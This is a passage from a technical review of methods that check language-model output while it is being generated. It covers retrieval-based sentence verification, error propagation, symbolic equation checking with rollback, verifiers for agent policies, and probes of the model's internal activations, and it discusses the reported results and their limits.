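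In prose, a false claim seems to make the next one more likely to be false, at least in some models, but there is little evidence that one early mistake causes errors throughout a biography. The case for checking each sentence before writing the next is stronger for reasoning, where later steps use earlier results.

### Checking only where the model is unsure

The early systems saved effort by checking a sentence only if the model had given a low probability to part of it. Varshney and colleagues' system first prompts the model to list the key concepts in the sentence it has just written. In one example, the model wrote that the baseball pitcher Rick Mahler was born in 1953 in Jupiter, Florida, and the concepts included the year and the place. The system scores each concept by its least probable token, because an average would hide some low probabilities. When naming a president, for instance,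 a model may give "Joe" a low probability, but once it has written "Joe", "Biden" is almost certain.

The system checks each doubtful concept, starting with the least certain. It writes a yes-or-no question about the concept, searches the web and answers the question from the results. When a concept fails, the system stops checking and has the model repair the sentence using the search results. In the example, the repair changed "Jupiter, Florida" to "Austin, Texas". The model then writes its next sentence from the repaired text.

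In a test on 150 topics, where people judged the first five sentences of each article, the system reduced GPT-3.5's hallucination rate from 47.5% to 14.5%. It detected about 88% of the errors and repaired 57.6% of those it detected. When it flagged a correct sentence by mistake, the repair did not introduce new errors. The system both searched the web and checked each sentence before writing the next, so we can't tell from this result how much of the reduction came from the timing.

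*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes FLARE, which uses the same signal to decide when to search. The model drafts its next sentence, and the system keeps it if every token's probability is above a threshold. Otherwise, the system searches for documents and the model writes the sentence again without the draft in its input.

FLARE also builds its search query from the draft, and a query that repeats an error can bring up misleading pages. It therefore either removes the low-probability words from the query or, like RARR, searches with a question instead. The two methods worked about equally well.

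Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE with GPT-3.5 on up to 500 examples from each of four datasets. On questions that require combining facts from two Wikipedia articles, FLARE gave the exact answer 51.0% of the time, compared with 39.4% with a single search before writing and 28.2% with no search. The gains on open-ended tasks were smaller, and FLARE did not significantly improve results on two further datasets, one of conversations and one of long explanations. On a set of commonsense questions, accuracy dropped once the system searched for more than half of the sentences, probably because unneeded documents distracted the model.

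These results support searching during writing, since the competing methods ran under the same settings and differed only in when and what they searched. They are weaker evidence for verification, because FLARE never compares a claim with the documents and accepts every rewritten sentence.

Low-probability triggers miss errors that the model makes confidently, and Chakrabarti's results suggest that these are common after a first mistake. The model's uncertainty rose at the start of the first false claim but fell by half within one token. Chakrabarti also tested semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question several times. It was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first in the run, and these later claims were nearly four times as numerous. A trigger is therefore most likely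 to catch the first error, and if it misses that one, the next few will be harder to detect from the model's uncertainty. This is a reason to check early and to avoid relying on uncertainty alone.

### EVER: checking every sentence

EVER, a system by Kang and colleagues, checks every sentence instead of waiting for a trigger. It first prompts the model to list the sentence's factual concepts, leaving out the subject's name and any subjective terms. For example, if the model has written that the artistic gymnast Shin Jea-hwan was born on November 2, 1998 and grew up in a family of traveling circus performers, the concepts are "artistic gymnast", the date and "traveling circus performers".

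It then writes a yes-or-no question for each concept, such as "Is Shin Jea-hwan an artistic gymnast?" The questions contain no pronouns, so each makes sense alone and the system can answer them all at the same time. In one version the model answers from memory, and in another it receives passages from a search. In both, it must give its reasoning before answering true, false or not enough information.

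The worked examples in EVER's prompt show how strict the "not enough information" verdict is. In one, the question is whether people regard Ada Lovelace as the first computer programmer. Many do, but the passage provided describes her work on the Analytical Engine, an early design for a computer, and doesn't mention this view. The right verdict is therefore "not enough information".

If the retrieved evidence contradicts a concept in the sentence, EVER changes that concept to match. If the evidence neither supports nor contradicts it, there is no correct value to insert, so the model rewrites the whole sentence using the retrieved passages and feedback on what failed. The rewritten sentence can contain new mistakes, so EVER checks it again. If a contradiction remains, EVER can repeat the repair. If the sentence still lacks evidence, EVER marks it with a "not sure" warning in a long text,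 or abstains when answering a short question.

One round of repair was usually enough. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and search, biographies scored 94.5% on FActScore after one round, 94.7% after two, 95.2% after three and 93.8% after four. Checking before abstaining also prevented some needless refusals. On a set of trivia questions with documents supplied, GPT-3.5 Turbo declined 14.7% of the questions when instructed to abstain if it lacked an answer, and answered 79.2% of the rest correctly. EVER declined 5.3% and answered 82.3% of the rest correctly.

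The main test used 183 biographies. The table compares EVER with RARR, which edits the finished answer, and with retrieval before writing. All figures are FActScores in percent.

| Writer | Uncorrected | EVER from memory | RARR | EVER with search | Retrieval before writing | Retrieval before writing, then EVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 36.8 | 46.7 | 37.8 | 76.9 | 79.4 | 86.4 |
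| Llama 2 13B | 40.3 | 47.5 | 41.5 | 79.5 | 79.9 | 87.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.8 | 75.2 | 74.3 | 94.5 | 92.7 | 95.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from the evidence. Llama 2 7B gained about 10 points when it checked itself from memory and about 40 when it had search results. It gained slightly more when it was given documents before writing and did no checking. Adding EVER to that setup gained another 7 points, and 3 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

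The difference between EVER and RARR is limited evidence for early checking, although both used Google and the same models to generate text. RARR improved Llama 2 7B by only one point, compared with about 20 points for a newer Llama model in Kim and colleagues' test. It may have worked poorly because Kang and colleagues had adapted its code to other models and another search service. The two systems also differ in how they write queries, judge evidence and edit text, so even a fair comparison would not isolate the effect of timing.

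EVER can be compared more closely with Chain-of-Verification on the older Llama 65B without retrieval, because both methods then check from memory, but Chain-of-Verification waits for the whole draft. The uncorrected model scored 55.9%, Chain-of-Verification 71.4% and EVER 72.9%. Checking early therefore added at most 1.5 points. Different prompts could also explain the difference, because Kang and colleagues took the Chain-of-Verification figure from its original paper and did not rerun the method. In Kim and colleagues' test, Chain-of-Verification without search made newer small models worse, so EVER's gains without retrieval may not carry over to those models either.

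Kang and colleagues also tested EVER on 500 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers each depend on several linked facts. Such questions should suit early checking, because an error in one step can ruin the next. When the model relied on its own memory, without retrieved evidence, EVER raised the share of exactly correct answers from 32.6% to 34.7%. With evidence for checking, it reached 42.3%, compared with 40.3% for CRITIC, which revises a complete chain of reasoning. But EVER may have had better evidence, because it used the passages that come with the questions, while CRITIC searched Google. When EVER also retrieved evidence before writing, it reached 51.4%, compared with 48.4% for IRCoT, which retrieves documents at each step but does not check the result.

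#### What "not enough information" covers

To see what lay behind the verdict "not enough information", Kang and colleagues had people examine 300 cases from the biographies.

| What the annotators found | Share |
|---|---|
| The evidence did not mention the point | 65% |
| The evidence was relevant but required a further inference | 15% |
| The statement was subjective | 9% |
| The verdict was wrong, because the evidence did support or contradict the point | 11% |

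In a quarter of the cases, the problem was a missing inference or an opinion, so better search would not necessarily have helped. One question asked whether the footballer Bobo Baldé had left a lasting impact on the sport, but the evidence covered only when he was born and his position as a defender. The study did not establish how many of the unmentioned points were true. Since EVER rewrites the whole sentence after this verdict, it probably removes some correct details along with the invented ones.

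Checking a sentence before the answer is complete can also lead to needless corrections. A model might write "Some websites have Curie teaching at Oxford in the 1920s" and then "In fact she never did." The full passage would be accurate, but a checker that sees only the first sentence may extract the Oxford claim and "correct" it.

#### Training on the corrected text

The corrected texts can also serve as training data. Kang and colleagues paired EVER's biographies with uncorrected ones and trained Llama 2 7B with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred text in each pair more probable relative to the other. The trained model then wrote biographies without any checking. Its FActScore rose from 36.8% to 47.3% when EVER had corrected the training texts from memory, about the same as the 46.7% that live checking from memory achieved. When EVER had used search results, the trained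 model reached 52.8%, far below the 76.9% from live checking with search. Training can apparently teach a model to avoid some wrong guesses, but it is not a substitute for looking facts up.

### Streaming-VR: repairing a sentence or the whole answer

*Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation* (Ko, Baek and Hwang, 2025) compares sentence-by-sentence repair with whole-answer repair more directly. Its system, Streaming-VR, has a writer, a verifier that labels each new sentence true or false, and a repairer that replaces the false ones. In the comparison system, the repairer rewrites the whole answer if any sentence is labeled false. Both systems use the same verdicts, so differences in error detection do not affect the comparison.

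The verifier in the main experiments was Mistral 7B, a small model, with additional training. No suitable collection of labeled sentences existed, so Ko and colleagues had GPT-4o create one from reference answers. It rephrased some sentences as true examples and inserted plausible false details into others. Only the last sentence of each training text could be false, so the verifier learned to judge a new sentence assuming that everything before it was correct.

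GPT-4o also made the repairs, using only the input the writer had received. In the "closed-book" condition, all the models worked from memory, without documents. The table gives results on ASQA, a collection of ambiguous questions whose answers should cover each possible meaning. The score, out of 100, combines overlap with a reference text and the number of correct answers that a question-answering program finds in the response.

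| Writer and condition | Uncorrected | Whole-answer repair | Sentence repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, closed-book | 26.4 | 32.3 | 32.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, closed-book | 28.4 | 32.2 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4o, closed-book | 35.7 | 32.3 | 32.2 |
| Mistral 7B, five passages | 33.7 | 35.2 | 35.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, five passages | 34.1 | 35.6 | 35.4 |
| GPT-4o, five passages | 36.0 | 35.4 | 35.4 |

The two methods never differ by more than 0.2 points. The results are similarly close on QuoteSum, a dataset whose answers combine quotations from several sources. Ko and colleagues present efficiency as the main advantage of Streaming-VR, since the repairer has less text to write.

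The closed-book scores all end up near 32, whichever model wrote the draft, which suggests that the repairer largely determines the quality of the result. When Ko and colleagues kept Llama 3.1 8B as the writer and changed the repairer, the closed-book score rose from 28.4 to 28.6 with Mistral 7B, to 28.8 with Llama itself and to 32.2 with GPT-4o. When Llama wrote, checked and repaired its own answers, the score fell slightly, to 28.2. A replacement is likely to improve the text only if it comes from a better model or uses better evidence.

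#### A verifier weaker than the writer

Both kinds of repair made GPT-4o's closed-book answers worse, lowering the score from 35.7 to about 32. Ko and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o overcorrects answers that were already good. The verifier may also be at fault, because the repairer acts only when the verifier reports an error, and here the verifier was a much smaller model judging GPT-4o's answers from memory.

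On ASQA, the verifier correctly judged 86.8% of test sentences made in the same way as its training data. If it is equally accurate on true and false sentences, it will wrongly flag at least one sentence in about 43% of error-free four-sentence answers. Whole-answer repair would then rewrite all of those answers. The false details that GPT-4o inserted may be easier to spot than a strong model's own mistakes, so the verifier's accuracy in practice could be lower.

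The amount of rewriting also suggests that the verifier flagged too many sentences. In the closed-book test, the sentence repairer wrote about 62 tokens for every 100 in GPT-4o's original answers and about 63 for every 100 in Llama 3.1 8B's. This is only a rough guide to how much the verifier flagged, because a replacement can be longer than the sentence it replaces. But a verifier that could tell good sentences from bad ones should have flagged far fewer of GPT-4o's sentences.

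A weak verifier can help a strong writer if it has something the writer lacks, such as a search result or a calculator. The verifier here had no such advantage. Even when the writer and the repairer received five passages, the verifier judged each sentence without them, and GPT-4o's score fell by 0.6 points. Ko and colleagues ruled out verifiers larger than the writer, partly to limit cost, so their experiments do not show whether a stronger verifier would have prevented the drop.

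#### Where the 37.6% figure comes from

Ko and colleagues write that error propagation caused inaccuracies in about 37.6% of answers, but this is a share of only the answers with at least one false sentence. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the questions and used their own verifier to label each sentence. They called an answer "derailed" if every sentence from the first false one to the end was false. Of the answers with at least one false sentence, 26.3% were derailed on ASQA and 48.9% on QuoteSum, and 37.6% is the average of the two.

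The calculation also does not show that one error caused another. If each sentence in a four-sentence answer had an even chance of being false, regardless of the others, 15 of the 16 equally likely patterns of true and false would contain a false sentence. In 4 of those 15, every sentence after the first false one is also false, including the pattern in which only the last sentence is false. So 4/15 of the incorrect answers, or 27%, would count as derailed even though no error caused another. This is about the figure for ASQA. For three-sentence answers, the share would be 3/7, or 43%.

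The verifier may also have inflated the count. It was trained on texts in which every sentence before the last was true, so its verdicts may be less reliable when an earlier sentence is false.

*Seeing Far and Clearly* (2025), a paper on models that describe images, uses a stricter definition. GPT-4o compares each sentence of a description with a correct account of the image and finds the first error. A later error counts as snowballed only if it logically depends on the first. Otherwise it counts as independent. By this standard, "She left Oxford in 1934" would count as snowballed, but a wrong birth year later in the same answer would not.

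### Does the rest of the answer improve?

In the Streaming-VR experiments, Ko and colleagues let the writing model finish each answer, then split it into sentences and passed these to the verifier one at a time. The repairer received the earlier corrections, but the writing model never continued from them, so the experiments did not test whether a correction improves what the model writes next.

In one of their examples, Llama 3.1 8B was asked whom Sam marries in the British television series *Foyle's War* and wrote a confused answer in which Sam marries two different women. Streaming-VR repaired the first sentence to say, correctly, that Sam marries Adam Wainwright. The last sentence of the old draft was also about a marriage, so the repaired version mentions the wedding twice. A model continuing from the corrected first sentence might have moved on to something else.

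Varshney and colleagues' system let the model continue from repaired sentences. It detected 88% of errors and repaired 57.6% of those, or about half of all errors. That alone would lower the hallucination rate from 47.5% to roughly 23%, but the measured rate was 14.5%. The repairs may have prevented errors in later sentences, but the retrieved passages could also explain the difference, because the system can give them to the model as context for its next sentence.

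Chakrabarti intervened in the text after an error, though without correcting the error itself. A stronger model, called the oracle, ran alongside the writer. For each possible next token x, their disagreement is

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

where p_M is the writer's probability and p_O the oracle's. If the writer gives "Oxford" a probability of 0.5 and the oracle gives it 0.05, δ is log 10, or about 2.3. Where the two models diverged beyond a threshold, the software replaced the writer's probabilities with

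q(x) ∝ p_M(x) × exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x))

Here μ is the average disagreement. The squared term makes a token less probable the further its disagreement is from μ, λ sets the strength of this effect, and ν keeps the average disagreement unchanged. This made the writer less likely to choose a token that it rated far more highly than the oracle did, without moving it closer to the oracle on average.

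In six models from three families, this reduced the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. When Chakrabarti applied it only between the end of one false claim and the start of the next claim, it prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors, so what happens just after an error affects the next claim. The false claim stayed in the text, so the experiment does not show the effect of correcting it. Chakrabarti describes the result as an upper limit, because a deployed system would rarely have a stronger model available at every token. Claude judged the claims using web search, and no person checked a sample of its verdicts.

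How far errors spread also affects how often a system should check. *RH-RAG* (2026) checks a long document one section at a time. It splits the section into claims, compares them with retrieved passages and calculates the share that the passages support. If that share reaches a threshold, it adds the section to the document. Otherwise it searches again, using the unsupported claims as queries, and the model revises the section. Checking a whole section gives the verifier more context than checking one sentence, which helps when a later sentence qualifies a claim. But if a false claim mainly makes the next claim more likely to be false, as in Zhao and colleagues' biographies, most of the follow-on errors will already be in the section when the check begins.

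## Checking reasoning steps with program code while the model writes

Asynchronous checking avoids pausing the model after every sentence. The model keeps writing while a separate process checks the text so far. If a check fails, the software stops the model, discards the text written since the checked point, adds a note about the error and lets the model continue from there. Elimelech and colleagues compare this to branch prediction, in which a computer processor predicts which instructions it will need next, starts on them early and discards the work if the prediction was wrong.

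Mathematics and logic suit this method because program code can test many of the steps in milliseconds. On logic puzzles with many constraints, *SymStep* (2026) found that reasoning step by step did worse than answering directly, because contradictions built up unnoticed. SymStep checks the steps with code but needs them in a prescribed format, while Elimelech and colleagues' equation checker and a system called interwhen work on free text.

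### One wrong step, from text to correction

Suppose a model has to integrate (x − 3)² from 0 to 3 and begins by expanding the square:

(x − 3)² = x² − 6x − 9

The last sign is wrong. If nobody corrects it, the model will integrate the right-hand side and get −45, which is impossible because a square is never negative. The correct expansion ends in + 9, and its integral is 9.

Elimelech and colleagues' system receives the model's text in small chunks. After each chunk, a program looks for newly completed equations by matching patterns in the text, without a second language model. It splits a chain such as a = b = c into a = b and b = c. It then tries to keep only identities, equations that should hold whatever values the symbols take. It drops equations with a single symbol on one side, such as x = θ/A, because these are usually definitions. It also drops very short equations and those whose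 two sides contain different symbols, such as x² + 2x + 1 = 0, which is an equation to solve for x. The program keeps the expansion above because both sides contain only x.

SymPy, a computer algebra program, then puts numbers into both sides and compares the results. At x = 2, the left side of the faulty expansion is 1 and the right side is −17. The comparison rule comes from *ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2025), a mathematics benchmark by the same researchers, which uses five sets of random values and requires agreement to within 0.002%. Comparing numbers is safer than using SymPy to rearrange one formula into the other, because equal formulas can look very different, as ½√x and e^(½(log x − 2 log 2)) do. Shalyt and colleagues found that SymPy could not recognize two of their five harder expressions for the number 1.

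The check has four possible outcomes: the equation holds, it fails, SymPy cannot evaluate it, or time runs out. Only a failed equation interrupts the model. "Holds" means the numbers agreed, which is strong evidence but not a proof.

By the time the check fails, the model may have started on the integral. The software deletes that text but keeps the faulty equation so that an inserted message can refer to it. The message is written as if the model were correcting itself: "Wait, the line above is not correct: the left-hand side is 1, but the right-hand side is −17. Let me redo that step." The model has to find the right expansion itself. If it writes x² − 6x + 9, both sides equal 1 at x = 2 and the writing continues. The system allows three rollbacks per question, then leaves further errors uncorrected.

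Redoing the last step does not help if an earlier step caused the error. *Verifiers in the Loop* (2026) describes a system that checks computer code while a model translates it into another programming language. In one example, a statement fails because an earlier call has already taken ownership of a value, so rewording the statement cannot fix the error. When the same error persists, the system rolls back further, from the statement to the block or function that contains it.

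The filters for identities can also misclassify equations. A model solving an equation might correctly write x² = 2x, which is true only for x = 0 and x = 2. Both sides contain x and neither is a single symbol, so under the rules above the equation would go to SymPy and fail the check.

### Which answers improved

Elimelech and colleagues tested the system on 2,700 easy-to-intermediate ASyMOB problems, which cover integrals, limits, series and other university mathematics. Three open models answered each problem five times without the checker and five times with it. The researchers later ran the same detection program on the unchecked answers to see which ones the system would have flagged.

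| Model | Correct without checking | Correct with checking | Answers that received a correction | Gain among flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% | 10.2 points |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% | 6.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% | 6.0 points |

Accuracy barely changed on unflagged answers, so nearly all of the improvement came from flagged ones. For Qwen3-30B, accuracy rose 10.2 points on the roughly 53% of answers that were flagged, which equals a gain of about 5.4 points overall, close to the measured 5.6. Each check took about 25 milliseconds of processor time, and the system used 6% to 7% more tokens.

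Most of the gain came from problems that the model could already solve some of the time. The researchers grouped problems by how many of four unchecked attempts had succeeded and measured the effect of checking on the fifth. With Qwen3-30B, problems solved one to three times out of four improved by 8.4 to 8.8 points and accounted for about 82% of the total gain. The number of problems it solved in all five attempts rose from 796 to 958. The other two models became only slightly more consistent, with this count rising from 428 to 451 for Gemma and from 254 to 255 for Qwen3-4B. These results fit a checker that points out slips but adds no knowledge or strategy.

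Many flags were unnecessary. Depending on the model, the checker found a violation in 22% to 72% of the wrong answers that models gave without live checking. Even at 72%, wrong answers would make up only about half of the flagged answers for Qwen3-30B. The rest were right without the checker's help, either because the model corrected its own mistake or because the flag was a false alarm. Elimelech and colleagues report no false alarm rate. They also did not test telling the model to redo randomly chosen steps, so part of the gain may come from the extra chance to reconsider.

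It is unclear how much the equation checker would help leading models, because the largest model that Elimelech and colleagues tested has 30 billion parameters. When Shalyt and colleagues let models run Python on the full ASyMOB benchmark, GPT-4o's score rose from 16.8% to 35.3%, but the stronger o4-mini's fell from 78.1% to 76.1%. These results may not apply to the equation checker, because both models are now old and had to choose when to use code, whereas the checker runs automatically.

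### interwhen: turning a train of thought into something code can check

Not all reasoning contains equations, and a true equation can still break the rules of a task. In the Game of 24, a player must combine four given numbers, using each once, to make 24. Given 1, 5, 5 and 5, a model might write 5 × 5 − 1 = 24, which is true but leaves out one of the fives. The correct solution is 5 × (5 − 1/5).

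*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a system from Microsoft Research and three universities, can catch this. It uses forking, which means that at regular intervals it copies the text so far and prompts the model to continue the copy with a short statement of its progress. In the Game of 24, the system adds "The expression that I found till now is" and an opening bracket to the copy. The model fills in the expression, and a program checks that it uses every number once and equals 24. The model keeps writing the original text during the check. If the check fails, the system discards everything written since the copy was made and adds feedback.

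The verifier returns true, false or unknown, and only "false" causes a rollback. After five failed corrections, interwhen abstains by returning "No solution", whereas Elimelech and colleagues' system lets the model continue after its third rollback. When a check confirms a complete solution to the Game of 24, interwhen instructs the model to stop reasoning, which is one reason it used about 38% fewer tokens than the unchecked model on that task.

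For logic puzzles, the model writes which facts it has assigned to which house, and the constraint solver z3 checks whether those assignments and clues such as "the cat owner lives next to the blue house" can all be true together. For programming tasks in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs and programs, the check is whether the code compiles.

Bhat and colleagues also ran the same verifiers on finished answers only. This isolates the effect of checking early better than the comparisons of sentence-by-sentence systems do. The table shows accuracy for a version of Qwen3-30B trained to reason at length. In the last two columns, the system could start again, with a limit of four attempts.

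| Task | No checking | interwhen, one attempt | Checking finished answers, four attempts | interwhen, four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 95.0% | 97.2% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Large logic puzzles | 79.2% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 99.5% |
| Counting turns and directions in a maze | 88.5% | 97.7% | 88.8% | 97.9% |
| Directions on a described map | 74.7% | 84.7% | 74.8% | 85.3% |
| Lean programs | 56.1% | 71.6% | 64.0% | 76.5% |

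Early checking helped most where the code could check little in the final answer. The maze and map questions are multiple choice, and checking only the finished answers used almost no extra tokens, so the verifiers can have rejected very few of them. The code could test much more in the moves and directions leading up to an answer. In the Game of 24, the final expression contains everything needed to judge it, and both methods reached the same accuracy.

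These puzzles are favorable cases for checking with code. The maze verifier has the grid in machine-readable form, and a program with the grid could find the path without a language model. Some feedback also reveals that the model's chosen option is wrong, which helps it guess among the remaining options. A more practical test is whether code can check work governed by rules written in ordinary language.

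### Turning written policies into verifiers

A language model acting as a customer service agent often has to follow a company's written rules when it issues refunds or changes accounts. It takes these actions through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software. In interwhen, a strong language model reads the rules in advance, writes a small program for each one, and lists the situations in which each program should run.

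One rule requires refunds for canceled orders to go to the original source of payment. When the agent requests a refund, the verifier compares the destination with that source. In this case the system makes the agent wait for the result, because deleting text in a rollback would not bring the money back. The agent also has to wait before any other tool call that changes something.

The generated code might not match the rule, so in one version of interwhen the language model writes the verifier, a formal statement of the rule in Lean, and a proof that the two agree on every input. Lean checks the proof, so a person only has to compare the formal statement with the original sentence. Bhat and colleagues did this for all 20 rules in a telecom policy and found no mismatches.

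They tested the system on telecom tasks from *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of simulated customer service. Qwen3-30B's score rose from 32.2% to 87.7%, and the written policy accounts for only part of the increase.

| Checks applied | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 32.2% |
| Rules from the written policy | 42.1% |
| The same, plus rules learned from trial runs | 71.1% |
| The same, plus a list of actions the request requires | 87.7% |

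The second set of rules came from running the model on ten separate training tasks and looking for requirements missing from the policy. For instance, the policy allowed the agent to add at most 2 GB of data, but the benchmark expected exactly 2 GB. For the last set, a small model read each request and listed the actions it required, and the verifier made sure that the agent had taken them all before finishing. The large gain comes partly from telling the agent what the benchmark expects. A company could do the same with its own unwritten rules, but it would have to discover them first. With verifiers proved in Lean, the score was 83.8%.

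In these tests, the agent had all the customer's information from the start. When it had to work with a simulated customer who also controlled the phone, the score rose from 24.6% to 55.3%. The same verifiers also worked with other models, raising GPT-5.4 mini's score from 71.5% to 94.7% in the easier setting. On a set of travel bookings without a written policy, the larger GPT-5.4 improved only from 55.0% to 57.7%.

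Blocking forbidden actions does not by itself help models complete more tasks. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 rules in Lean for the retail, airline and telecom parts of the same benchmark and checked every tool call against them before it ran. Without the guard, five Qwen models made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, and with it they made none. The share of tasks completed was 72.7% without the guard, 70.9% when the guard explained its refusals (not a significant change), and 68.9% when it only refused.

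Sankar and colleagues also used Lean to search for a permitted alternative to a refused call. If an agent has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and tries to spend 70 more, the program can propose 40 and prove that the policy allows it, provided a smaller amount is acceptable for the task. The search found a permitted change for 88 of 252 calls refused because of a wrong value. This is a rare case of code supplying a correction as well as detecting the error, though the researchers tested it only on recorded refusals.

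A proof guarantees that the verifier matches its formal rule but not that the rule is complete. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) acknowledges that its own run-time checks cannot enforce a condition that the policy omits. Vague rules, by contrast, can make checks too strict. One rule in a safety benchmark told agents not to use tools before they had the necessary information, and Bhat and colleagues' verifiers interpreted such rules strictly. With all checks applied, the safety score rose from 48.8% to 72.3%, but helpfulness on tasks that the agent could have done safely fell from 98.2% to 89.3%.

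### When the extracted state is wrong

A correct verifier can still give the wrong verdict if its input is wrong. Bhat and colleagues compared about 12,000 states extracted from maze reasoning with the true ones and found that five were wrong and 15 were missing. A missing state leads to the verdict "unknown", so the only harm is a missed check. They found no extraction errors in 14,587 tool calls, whose structure lets a program read the values directly, or in 398 values that a small model extracted from users' messages. Extraction may be harder when the reasoning is longer and less orderly.

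To work out when imperfect checking is still worthwhile, Bhat and colleagues treat reasoning as a series of steps after which the text is either sound or faulty. At each step, a sound text becomes faulty with probability δ, and a faulty one recovers by itself with probability γ. Over a long run, the text is sound for a share γ/(γ + δ) of the steps. With checking, the probability a of staying sound and the probability b of recovering become

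a = β′(1 − δ) + (1 − β′)φ_safe

b = βφ_fix + (1 − β)γ

and the share of sound steps becomes b/(b + 1 − a). Here β is the probability that the verifier catches a fault, and φ_fix is the probability that the feedback then repairs it. The verifier leaves a sound text alone with probability β′, and φ_safe is the probability that a sound text stays sound after a false alarm.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a weak model goes wrong at 10% of steps and recovers from 5% of faults at each step, so its text is sound a third of the time. A verifier catches 80% of faults, and its feedback repairs 60% of those. It also raises a false alarm on 10% of sound steps, and 70% of these stay sound. With checking, the model's text is sound 80% of the time. A stronger model that goes wrong at 5% of steps and recovers from half of its faults is sound 91% of the time without checking and 89% with the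 same verifier. It would have corrected many of its faults anyway, so the harm from false alarms outweighs the benefit of the repairs.

In this model, checking cannot make results worse if the verifier never raises a false alarm and feedback repairs faults at least as often as the language model does unaided. Where false alarms are likely, Bhat and colleagues suggest milder feedback that the language model can ignore. They measured the probabilities for two telecom rules, which are easier to check than the rules in most tasks, and found no false alarms and no failed repairs. Compliance with those rules rose from 62% to 100%.

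### What code cannot check

Suppose the model misreads (x − 3)² in the earlier integral as (x − 2)². It expands this correctly to x² − 4x + 4, integrates from 0 to 3 and gets 3. Elimelech and colleagues' checker finds no error because every equation is true, but the correct answer is 9. ASyMOB contains only symbolic problems, which leave less room for misreading than problems described in words, so the system might miss a larger share of errors in everyday use.

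Code that checks each result can also miss an incomplete answer. If a model solves x² = 9 and reports only x = 3, substituting 3 into the equation confirms that solution but doesn't reveal that −3 is missing. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, calls this a "completeness blind spot". In Yin's small experiments, adding verification did not improve accuracy in mathematics or programming. One verifier had passed all 42 of its own tests, but the language model it was meant to check sent it the wrong subproblems.

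The share of reasoning that code can test varies greatly between subjects. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to translate finished reasoning into a structured form, checked what it could with code and gave the rest to another language model to judge. Code handled 80.7% of the checks on calculation steps in competition mathematics, but 2.8% in stories about family relationships. With the strongest model tested, *VeryTrace* solved 90.0% of the mathematics problems and Chain-of-Verification solved 86.7%, a difference of one problem in 30. The two methods were about equal on the family stories, at 70.0% and 70.3%.

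Most factual prose is closer to the family stories. The sentence about Marie Curie contains no equation and breaks no rule of logic. If the text added that she died in 1934 at the age of 76, a program could subtract her birth year, 1867, and detect an error, but it couldn't determine whether a date or the age was wrong. A fork of the model could turn "taught at Oxford" into the entry "employer: Oxford", but to check it the code would again need a source, in this case a trusted record of where Curie worked.

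## Detecting false statements from the model's internal activity

Some verifiers use values that the model already computes as it writes, so they need neither program code nor a source. These values include the probability of each token and the activations, which are the lists of numbers that the model's layers pass along before the last layer produces the probabilities. If these values differ between true and false statements, a program can flag "Oxford" in the sentence about Marie Curie as soon as the word appears.

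### Uncertainty over wording and over fact

The simplest signal is the probability of the token that the model chose. Suppose that after "Curie taught at" the model gives "Oxford" a probability of 0.5 and "Cambridge" and "Harvard" 0.25 each. Researchers often report the inverse of the chosen token's probability, here 2, as its perplexity. Entropy takes every candidate into account:

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

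The sum is over all tokens v in the vocabulary. In the example, it equals 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. It would be zero if the model assigned one token a probability of 1.

Both measures can be high when the model is uncertain only about the wording. A model that has learned where Curie taught might continue with "the Sorbonne", "the University of Paris" or "a university in Paris". The probability is spread over several tokens, although every continuation gives the same fact. *HalluScan* (2026) points out that differently worded answers with the same meaning inflate ordinary entropy.

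Semantic entropy removes this effect. The model answers the same question several times, another model groups the answers that imply one another, and the system calculates the entropy of the groups' shares. If Curie taught in Paris according to three of five answers and at Oxford according to the other two, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4 and the entropy is 0.97 bits. With five answers, it ranges from 0 when all agree to 2.32 bits when all differ, according to *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026).

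Semantic entropy is harder to apply to long texts because there is no single question to repeat. Obeso and colleagues cut the text off just before each name or date, had the model continue it ten times and compared the continuations. But the continuations can differ in meaning and all be true. After "Curie won", one might mention her two Nobel Prizes and another the Davy Medal, so the semantic entropy would be high even if the model had learned all of these facts correctly.

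Low entropy doesn't guarantee truth either. If the model answers "Oxford" all ten times, the semantic entropy is zero even if Oxford is wrong. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) describes entropy as a measure of confidence, so entropy is also low when a model confidently invents something or has learned to reply "I don't know". On questions about citations, lower entropy went with more errors, the reverse of the usual relationship. Chakrabarti's finding that uncertainty falls soon after a first false claim is another example of this weakness.

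### How Obeso and colleagues train a probe

A probe can learn to recognize errors from labeled examples, without treating uncertainty as a stand-in for falsehood. For each token i, the probe that Obeso and colleagues built takes the activations hᵢ from a layer about 95% of the way through the model, which would be layer 76 of 80, and calculates

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight from the list w, adds up the results and adds a constant b. The sigmoid function σ turns the total into a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the token belongs to a false entity. For example, with three activations of 2, −1 and 0.5, weights of 1, 0.5 and 2, and b = −1, the total is 1.5 and the score is 0.82. The calculation is the same for real models, which have thousands of activations per layer.

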